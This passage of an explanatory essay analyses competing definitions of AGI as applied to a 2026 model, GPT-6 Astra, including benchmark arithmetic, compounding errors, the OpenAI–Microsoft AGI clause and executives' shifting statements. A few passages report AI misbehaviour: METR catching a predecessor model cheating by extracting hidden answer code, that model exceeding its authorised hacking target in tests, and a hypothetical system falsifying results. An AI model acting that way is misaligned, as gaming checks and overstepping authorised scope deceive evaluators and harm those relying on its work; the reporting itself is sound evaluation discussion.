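Huang's 2024 standard is the easiest to meet. It requires beating most people by 8 percent, and Astra does so on Humanity's Last Exam, where its score of 57 percent would be extraordinary for a person. But Huang also spoke of doing well on every test one could imagine, and it is hard to say that Astra met that condition when three rival models beat it on this exam.

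How a grader treats memory could decide Astra's result on the AGI Score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96 percent or more on tests of finding the right item in very long texts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also keep notes when its working memory fills up and search what came before. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably dismiss these features as a workaround, but a grader who followed DeepMind's approach would count them. Their scores could differ by 10 points on memory storage alone.

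The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the easiest to show a system fails, because it requires success in *every* non-physical occupation, so one clear failure is enough. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard isn't the same as the institute's 90th percentile, and the test used Astra's successor. Still, the original Astra is unlikely to have done better than a newer version across all office work.

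The case for Astra as a worker is strongest in software. Latent.Space's review *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes early testing that used more than 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The reviewers call Astra a fully capable AI engineer and put its cost at under $6 an hour. They chose the tasks themselves and had no comparison group of engineers, so this is weaker evidence than Epoch's test. If they are right, Astra can do one well-paid occupation, which is far short of most occupations.

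### The same system on a different mix of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* offers a mathematical reason for the conflicting verdicts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. In simplified form, the system's overall performance is

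$$G_{\mu}(A) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, A)$$

Here A is the system, τ is a kind of task, μ(τ) is that kind's share of all tasks, and Π(τ, A) is the system's score on it, from 0 to 1. A benchmark and a job can use the same scores Π and still give different totals, because their task shares μ differ.

Suppose a hypothetical system succeeds at 95 percent of clearly specified tasks and 30 percent of open-ended ones. On a benchmark where 90 percent of the tasks are clearly specified, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30, or 88.5 percent. In a job where only 40 percent of the tasks are clearly specified, it scores 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 30, or 56 percent. If both definitions require 80 percent, the system meets the benchmark-based definition but not the task-based one.

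Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict on whether a system meets a definition. If "small" means replacing one task in a hundred, the average score can shift by at most one percentage point, so the verdict can change only for a system close to the threshold. Slightly changing every task is more serious, because a model that solves a set of problems in their usual wording might fail many of them after a light rewrite.

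### Clear questions and unclear jobs

Benchmarks contain many clearly specified tasks because those are the easiest to score. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. It bases a two-hour task on what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since an experienced employee would already know the code and the people. In METR's earlier research, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when they were based on the whole work instead of an automatic check. A program can pass every automatic check and still be so hard to maintain that no team would accept it.

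Being easy to mark also makes a task easy to train on, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts and so needs a way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Benchmarks therefore tend to over-represent the work that developers can most easily train models to do, even when no test questions have leaked.

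METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best model on the design task, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are only a few of these tasks, so they give little evidence of how quickly the gap is closing.

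Real requests also leave out details. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the user wanted a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. Astra's predecessor worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. A human assistant should ask the same question, but a benchmark that scores only the finished site would not count it. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks at the right moment.

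According to Faisal, OpenAI found that its models do worse on the tasks its own employees give them than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using internal data published by OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, METR's chart predicted time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which implies that the chart would have predicted roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

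Part of this gap may come from how each side counts human time. A repair that takes an insider 16 minutes might take a new hire two hours, and METR's times are closer to the new hire's. Naam also inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on Epoch's index instead of measuring them directly. A factor of 33 is too large to attribute confidently to these two problems, but it is not an exact measure of how much tests overstate ability.

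### How errors compound

Errors accumulate over the steps of any long job, as they do over the stages of a freelance project. Suppose a job has ten steps and the system gets each right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a job has ten steps and a system has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole job correctly about 60 percent of the time. A benchmark that tested the steps separately would score the system at 95 percent, but an employer who needs the whole job done correctly would get that only about 60 percent of the time.

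| Steps in the job | 95% reliable at each step | 99% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

People make errors too, and most finish long jobs by noticing and fixing their mistakes. If the system in the example fixed half of its errors, its effective reliability would rise to 97.5 percent per step, and it would complete the ten-step job 78 percent of the time. If it fixed nine in ten, it would succeed 95 percent of the time. The ability to check one's own work can therefore matter more than a few extra points of accuracy, but a test that scores single answers barely measures it.

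Retrying raises a model's success rate less when the model fails the same tasks every time. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50 percent. Three attempts at each task would raise that to only 62.5 percent, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks the model always fails. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, three attempts would raise the rate to 87.5 percent. Reaching even 62.5 percent requires someone who can tell which attempt worked.

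A single step of that kind can keep a whole job from being automated. A bookkeeper might spend 90 percent of the week on invoices and payroll and 10 percent getting missing receipts from clients. A system that does the first part perfectly but can't do the second automates 90 percent of the hours, yet the firm still needs a bookkeeper. A firm with ten bookkeepers, though, may then need only one.

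Huxiu reports a real case in which an AI's weak judgement outweighed its other abilities. The AI ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Astra was released only a week before the article appeared, so an earlier model presumably made most of those decisions. Many human owners also lose money that early, so the loss is less informative than the late rent and careless approvals, which competence at stock or prices wouldn't make up for.

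### Top marks without a job

A system could in principle pass every test in a benchmark-based definition and still be unemployable. It might score above the 99th percentile in all ten of DeepMind's faculties but falsify its results in one task out of 200, when it can't finish honestly. That would lower its benchmark score by half a percentage point. In an accounts department that gave it 1,000 tasks a year, it would produce about five sets of false figures, and no firm would keep an accountant who did that.

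When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Astra seems better behaved. In OpenAI's test of how models react to a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

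Exams for people leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. An accounting exam doesn't check whether candidates will recognise their clients the next morning, because almost all of them will. A machine may pass the exam without having any of these untested abilities. So although people with excellent scores in every cognitive faculty generally do hold jobs, a machine with the same scores may not be able to. Defenders of benchmarks can answer that this only calls for another test. Testers can add the missing abilities one at a time as they discover them, but the benchmark will gradually become more like a trial period at work.

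### Most paid work without general ability

The reverse is also possible. An economy might have 500 occupations that all pay the same total wages, and 300 programs that each outperform the workers in a different occupation. If a simple dispatcher sends each request to the right program, the combined system would do 60 percent of economically valuable work without supervision, which would satisfy the wording of OpenAI's Charter.

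This collection has no general ability, since none of the programs can learn a new occupation or adapt to new tax rules. It would do badly on ARC-AGI-3 and in most of the ten domains of the AGI Score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a machine can replace a worker because it is cheap or easy to copy, even if it does not match the worker's mind.

The natural objection is that nobody could build the 300 programs, because most jobs involve surprises and a program that could do a whole job would already have to be fairly general. This is convincing for a social worker's job but less so for a ticket checker's. The objection makes the example unlikely in practice, but it also implies that a task-based definition works only as long as real jobs happen to require general ability.

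### Results from several systems

Claims that AGI has arrived sometimes rest on the combined achievements of different models, much as the dispatcher combines programs. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The proof is impressive evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it or that the stronger model can also do a paralegal's job.

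Combining the best results of several models describes a system that doesn't exist. On Epoch's indexes, Astra leads in mathematics with 170 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra in software engineering by 167 to 164. A list of what "AI" can do would include both leading scores, but neither model has both. The same problem affects a test in the AGI Society's comparison. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. If one model completed four tasks and another completed four others, their combined total would be eight, but neither would have passed.

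Even the AGI Society has to rely on results from earlier GPT models for two tests in its table, Turing's game and the Lovelace test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain. New models usually keep their predecessors' abilities, but not always. On OpenAI's page, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 67.4 percent on the coding test DeepSWE, below the older Fable 5's 69.9 percent, although a difference that small could be chance.

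A company can fairly claim the combined abilities of several models if it sells them as one product that chooses between them. Testers can then examine that product as a whole, including how often it picks the wrong model. An unreleased model wouldn't count, because no customer can use it.

### One claim, six positions

In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, published a systematic attempt to show how the verdict depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* assesses, from six positions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed the claim from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, and no particular person made it in those words.

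| Position | Result |
|---|---|
| Better performance on a set of tasks | Certifies the claim, if one accepts the set as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI has replaced labour |
| Levels of AGI | "Emerging", below Competent AGI |
| Ten psychological domains | Not AGI, mainly because of poor long-term memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI |
| AGI has no single usable definition | Declines to answer yes or no |

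The claim met only the performance-based definition. Aguilera Briones traces this to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use it for someone whose whole range of abilities a machine must match, but under the claim the machine only has to do better on many separate tasks. Anyone who associates the phrase with the stricter test and doesn't notice the easier one will find the claim more convincing than they should.

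Supporters of the claim could argue that the strict definitions are too demanding, since a machine that does most of an educated adult's work hardly needs an adult's memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this has merit, but says it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and that people should make that argument openly.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that the results need independent testing. The reliance on one scorer matters most for a separate set of ratings, which gave each kind of definition a high, partial or low mark on five criteria, such as how precisely it specifies the humans for comparison. The performance-based definition got four lows and one partial, the worst marks of the five that propose a measure, but another scorer might have rated it higher. The conflict between the verdicts depends less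 on the scoring, because anyone can check that "many tasks" is a weaker requirement than "the whole range".

The evidence in the table is also from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show which definitions Astra meets. The learning-based result relied on a best competition score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where Astra now scores 95 percent. Denying that Astra meets a learning-based definition would require a different reason, such as the lack of evidence about learning over months.

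Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that human-level intelligence is already here. Their conclusion is easiest to accept if "human-level" means as capable overall as some ordinary person, since no ordinary person could match Astra's results in mathematics and science. The most direct objection is that, under a strict benchmark-based definition, very high scores in some areas can't make up for lacking an ability that ordinary people have, such as remembering last week without notes. Chen and colleagues could answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. That is true and a good reason not to make memory a condition of intelligence, but many people with severe amnesia can't do the jobs they used to do.

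## What happened when AGI became a term in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract?

From July 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This provision, usually called the AGI clause, gave the two companies opposite interests in the definition. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would let it keep its newest technology from Microsoft or sell it through other companies, while Microsoft was better off with a late declaration or none. The contract is therefore evidence against the claim that commerce always loosens the term, because Microsoft wanted a high threshold.

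### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment and a plan to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The plan excluded anything that counted as AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company could license any given technology but did not have to.

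The announcement also described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and do so in more fields than any one human. This is far stricter than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, since a system could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs without being a world expert in anything. The contract used the easier standard, defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The 36-page agreement became public as a trial exhibit in May 2026, and The Verge (2026) reported the definition in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

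That is the Charter's wording with one change, from "systems" to "a system". Read literally, the change excludes a collection of single-job programs, which could have counted as AGI under the Charter. The lawyers may not have intended this, and they did not fix the Charter's other gaps, such as how to count "most".

OpenAI's nonprofit board could fill those gaps because it would determine when the company had reached AGI (Fortune, 2024). Jin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the contract required only that the board declare AGI in good faith. Good faith concerns the board's honesty more than the system's abilities, so a board that sincerely overestimated the system might have met the requirement. Microsoft could still have sued and tied up the declaration in court.

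Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted the clause. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Jin reports that some executives objected to the clause as arbitrary and unenforceable, but that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, agreed to it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI.

Internal emails fit both accounts. GeekWire quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying in June 2019 that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. In 2018, Microsoft's head of AI research had written that he saw no immediate breakthrough in AGI at OpenAI. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft must have thought it was giving up little by agreeing to a clause that took effect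 only at AGI.

OpenAI's founders may have gone further with the idea that AGI should end ordinary commercial arrangements. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company, testified that they had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once someone had "figured out" AGI. His dispute with OpenAI gave him an obvious interest in remembering the discussions this way.

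### 2023: the $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the new agreement added a financial test for AGI. The companies did not disclose the test, but The Information reported it in December 2024 after obtaining documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the report, which Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

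The figure came from the limits OpenAI had placed on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling in Musk's lawsuit, lists Microsoft's limits as $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on the additional $2 billion it invested in 2021, and $60 billion on its 2023 investment. These add up to $92 billion, the amount Futurism gives for Microsoft's share of the test. Other early investors presumably account for the rest.

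The limit on the 2023 investment was also due to rise by 20 percent a year, starting in January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would have risen from $60 billion to $72 billion that month and to $86.4 billion a year later, raising Microsoft's total from $92 billion to $104 billion and then to about $118 billion. A threshold tied to the limits would have risen with them, even if neither the technology nor anyone's idea of intelligence had changed.

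Later reporting suggests that the profit test applied to a second category, called "sufficient AGI", which the companies added in 2023. Combining Jin's account with that of The Decoder gives two separate tests:

| | AGI | Sufficient AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Ability to earn investors their maximum profits |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board, in good faith | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval |
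| What it triggers | OpenAI can limit Microsoft's access to future technology | OpenAI can sell or license all its technology through other cloud providers |

The common summary that OpenAI and Microsoft "defined AGI as $100 billion in profit" is at best incomplete, because press reports describe the profit condition as an extra requirement. The Decoder's earlier article describes it as an addition to the work-based definition, while later reports describe it as a separate, higher tier. Press accounts also disagree about how much Microsoft stood to lose. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

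Microsoft gained most from the profit test. It would keep its exclusive position until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay investors in full, and it had a say in deciding when they could. This is quite an ordinary repayment condition, but calling it a kind of AGI was unusual.

### What the profit test measured

A system could pass the profit test without being general. Software that only chose which advertisement to show each person could earn $100 billion over several years, yet be unable to write a letter or learn a card game. It would fail every definition of AGI covered so far, except perhaps a list of tests its owner chose.

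A general system could also fail, because profit depends on competitors as well as on what the system can do. Suppose a system brings in $50 billion a year and costs $25 billion a year to run. It makes $100 billion in profit in four years. If a rival then releases an equally good system, and competition cuts the first one's revenue to $30 billion a year, the same total takes 20 years. If prices fall to cost, the system never reaches $100 billion, although its abilities haven't changed. The system would also fail if its owner gave it away for the public good, which fits poorly with OpenAI's mission.

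The test required OpenAI to have systems capable of earning the $100 billion, even if it had not yet earned it. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual profits would have delayed any declaration for many years. But judging capability requires a forecast of prices, costs and competition, and the wording reported by The Information includes no time limit. Without one, even a business that earns $1 billion a year would reach $100 billion after a century. Two honest accountants could therefore disagree about whether a system had passed, even though the dollar figure makes the test look easier to check than the Charter's "most economically valuable work".

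The change made AGI, or at least its second tier, harder to declare. It also made the criterion what a system's owner can earn rather than what the system can do. The two are loosely related, since customers rarely pay $100 billion more than something costs unless it does useful work. But profit doesn't show whether the system does many kinds of work or only one.

### 2025: a dispute over who decides

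The clause became a bargaining tool in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. Microsoft could block the conversion because major changes needed the approval of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had made 85 percent of the initial contributions, according to GeekWire. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. OpenAI, in turn, could threaten to declare AGI. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, or else keep its exclusive access after AGI.

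According to Jin's unnamed sources, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer. Programming is one occupation, so this would have been a very generous reading of "most economically valuable work". This account is the clearest evidence in the contract's history that money created pressure towards a lower threshold, but it describes only a discussion, and OpenAI did not go through with the idea.

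Nadella had already said on a podcast in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. He proposed that the real test would be global economic growth of 10 percent a year, which would double the world economy in a little over seven years.

OpenAI could not have manipulated that test by choosing favourable tasks. But growth figures, like employment figures, could take years to show the effects of a general system, and Microsoft would have kept its rights in the meantime. Nadella's objection to self-declared AGI is still sound, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of a claim that releases it from its obligations. By the same reasoning, Microsoft should not have had a veto over "sufficient AGI".

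The two companies settled in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would still have to make the declaration, so the panel could reject a premature claim but could not start the process. OpenAI did not name the experts there, explain who would choose them or give the test they would apply. The panel's independence would have removed the conflict of interest, but the term would have remained ambiguous, because disinterested experts also reach opposite verdicts when they use different definitions.

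By then, even the public version of the definition was becoming less strict. Fortune (2025), reporting the settlement, described OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. No company had to change the Charter's wording, but this journalist's paraphrase loosened its definition by leaving out physical work and including systems that only equal people.

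The settlement also reduced what depended on AGI, and a further agreement six months later removed nearly all of the rest:

| Microsoft's position | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's service for developers | Until AGI | Ended |
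| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, Microsoft still gained from a late verdict, though less than before. For every $100 of revenue share that OpenAI stopped paying after a verdict, Microsoft would have lost $100 in income but gained about $27, ignoring tax, because it now owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. The settlement also let Microsoft pursue AGI independently, which the earlier contract had restricted.

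### February 2026: Amazon's conditions

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included a similar condition. On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that $35 billion of the investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The companies were still negotiating those terms. Two days later, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion first and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

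No public document confirms that the final deal mentions AGI. Amazon's filing refers to a milestone that could oblige Amazon to invest the remaining money at five business days' notice, but GeekWire reports that the company redacted what the milestone is. According to the copy of the filing on Boardroom Alpha, the obligation ends if Amazon has not invested by 31 December 2028. The milestone could equally be a revenue target, but if it were AGI, OpenAI would have a $35 billion incentive to declare AGI before that date.

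On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, had not changed. They did not give the definition, so readers could not tell whether they meant the Charter's wording, the profit test or both. The statement reassured investors, but they could not learn from it what OpenAI would have to build.

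### April 2026: dates instead of AGI

The clause lasted two more months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies renegotiated because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

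The announcement does not mention AGI, so we can only infer from that phrase that the clause has ended. Willison and The Decoder both make this inference, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. It seems safe, because the rights and payments the announcement covers now end on fixed dates or at a fixed amount.

OpenAI negotiated much of what a declaration of AGI would have given it, most importantly the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. In exchange, it gave up the chance to stop its payments to Microsoft early. Microsoft lost its exclusive position but no longer faced the risk that a panel of experts would end those payments.

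Other industries had already learned to avoid conditions like the AGI clause. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After long legal fights over what early bonds covered, issuers switched to conditions that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to regulatory approval by a certain date. AGI has no equivalent measurement or regulator, and the October panel was an attempt to create one.

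OpenAI's most prominent claim to have reached AGI came after the contract dropped the AGI clause. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended some of Microsoft's rights. The April terms removed that incentive, so the contract can't explain the claim, though a company seeking customers and investors has other reasons to announce a breakthrough.

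### AGI in court

Musk's legal campaign against OpenAI added a third party with an interest in where the AGI threshold was set. An early complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI and then locked the technology away for private gain. It cited GPT-4, released in March 2023, and quoted Microsoft's own scientists, who thought the model "could reasonably be viewed" as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system. A low threshold would have helped Musk argue that OpenAI had broken its promises. But describing a model as an incomplete AGI system usually implies that it is not yet AGI, and few of the definitions researchers have proposed would count GPT-4 as AGI.

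The trial began the week the clause ended, and it never tested this argument. The Information reports that AGI came up constantly but that neither side examined it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and limited them to deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Good Morning America (2026) reports that on 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the claims. The case made the 2019 definition public, but it ended without a ruling on what the definition meant or whether any system had met it.

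## How have AI company leaders changed what they call AGI?

No contract or court ruling settles what AGI means, so most people learn what companies mean by it from interviews, blog posts and product launches. Finding out whether a leader has diluted the term requires comparing each statement with the same person's earlier ones, because a low standard may have been low from the start.

### Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026

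In February 2023 OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this reasonably consistent with the definitions others in the field had offered. That September, Altman set a much lower standard when he described AGI to *New York* magazine as the equivalent of a median human one could hire as a co-worker. Anyone who claims that Altman later lowered the threshold therefore has to specify which of these two definitions they are using as the starting point.

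By December 2024, Altman was playing down the consequences of AGI. Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, quotes Altman's guess that AGI would come sooner than most people think and would "matter much less". Nearly two years earlier, OpenAI had said that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman's guess is about the effects of AGI, not what a system must be able to do, but the two are hard to separate, since a system smarter than people at nearly everything would presumably matter a great deal.

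A month later Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. He said that, for each level, one could find people who would call it AGI.

In February 2025, Altman's blog post *Three Observations* defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This standard is clearly lower than OpenAI's of two years earlier, because "human level" is easier to reach than "smarter than humans" and "many fields" is narrower than "generally". It is about as strict as the median co-worker standard, and possibly a little stricter.

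After that, Altman mostly avoided definitions. In August 2025, when CNBC asked him about GPT-5 and AGI, he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). Fortune (2025) found this retreat striking in the head of a company that had raised billions of dollars on the promise of AGI. It also cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. In October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he grouped "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" together as what OpenAI was trying to build. By the end of the year, Windows Central reports, he was suggesting that AGI might already have "whooshed by".

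Sam Altman made his most direct claim in a Forbes profile, apparently early in 2026, saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the same reporter that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks. The correction suggests that he was not only trying to lower the threshold for AGI, since he would then have had no reason to take the claim back.

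In August 2026, Altman forecast in TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Within days he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. He said this on *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, an episode of the Sources podcast. Its host, Alex Heath, had written the 2024 article about the lowered bar.

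The two remarks don't contradict each other, since a person can expect to use a word while thinking badly of it. But the forecast is almost impossible to check if the term is poorly defined and Altman decides when to apply it to a system that outsiders can't see.

Altman hinted at a standard around the same time, at a preview of GPT-6 Astra for important customers. He said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing" (quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Invention is the fourth of OpenAI's five levels. It is also a much higher standard than matching a median co-worker, since most people never invent anything that matters. Altman has both raised and lowered his standard, and for most of the period he didn't state one.

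### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed reporters before the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Headlines that day announced that AGI had arrived, but Brockman had hedged the claim in several ways.

In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought people would look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) cites a firmer version from the Washington Post, in which Brockman again left the decision to the reader but said, "I think we're there."

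When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this exchange from a report in The New Stack and concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. Altman had also used the word "spiritual" months earlier, but he was withdrawing a claim, while Brockman was making one. Siegler also notes that both men described the launch as people might one day remember it. A prediction about what people will say in two years is safe to make at a launch because nobody can test it yet.

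Reports of the briefing paired the claim with different definitions of AGI. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's "most economically valuable work". Brockman's own view has to come from two longer interviews, one from the spring and one recorded shortly before the launch.

In a spring interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AGI had been achieved. Brockman said that many people would call the existing systems AGI, but that he was "basically like 70-80% there". He said the systems were superhuman at writing code but still struggled with some basic tasks, and admitted that where to draw the line was more a matter of "vibe" than of science. He expected AGI within a couple of years. Its abilities would still be uneven,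 he said, but its minimum ability would be high enough "for almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer".

This is the closest he came to a threshold. It is looser than his own company's definition because it leaves out physical work, which the Charter's wording includes, and doesn't require the system to be better than people. But it is stricter about the range of tasks, requiring "almost any" rather than the Charter's "most".

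Brockman also said that if someone had shown him the systems of spring 2026 five years earlier, he would have agreed that they were what OpenAI had been talking about. By his own account, his standard had risen. He attributed the change to how little the real systems resembled what OpenAI had pictured. A person who imagines a machine that can write a program tends to assume that it can also do the easier things a programmer does, and discovers only later that it can't.

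In the second interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI had to do with learning, and asked whether it was enough for a model to write things down or whether it had to keep learning after its training. Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. His own test was roughly whether a system behaves as one would expect of a real AI, by learning from its user and adapting to what that person needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by keeping notes in a scratchpad.

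This may not be Brockman's own definition, because the question he was answering already assumed that learning was what mattered. It also doesn't explain why Astra would be AGI when earlier models could keep notes too, and he said himself that their scratchpads had worked surprisingly well. Researchers who treat stored notes as a workaround for missing memory would reject the test. A learning-based definition also needs evidence of how well Astra learns from a user over weeks or months, which Brockman did not measure.

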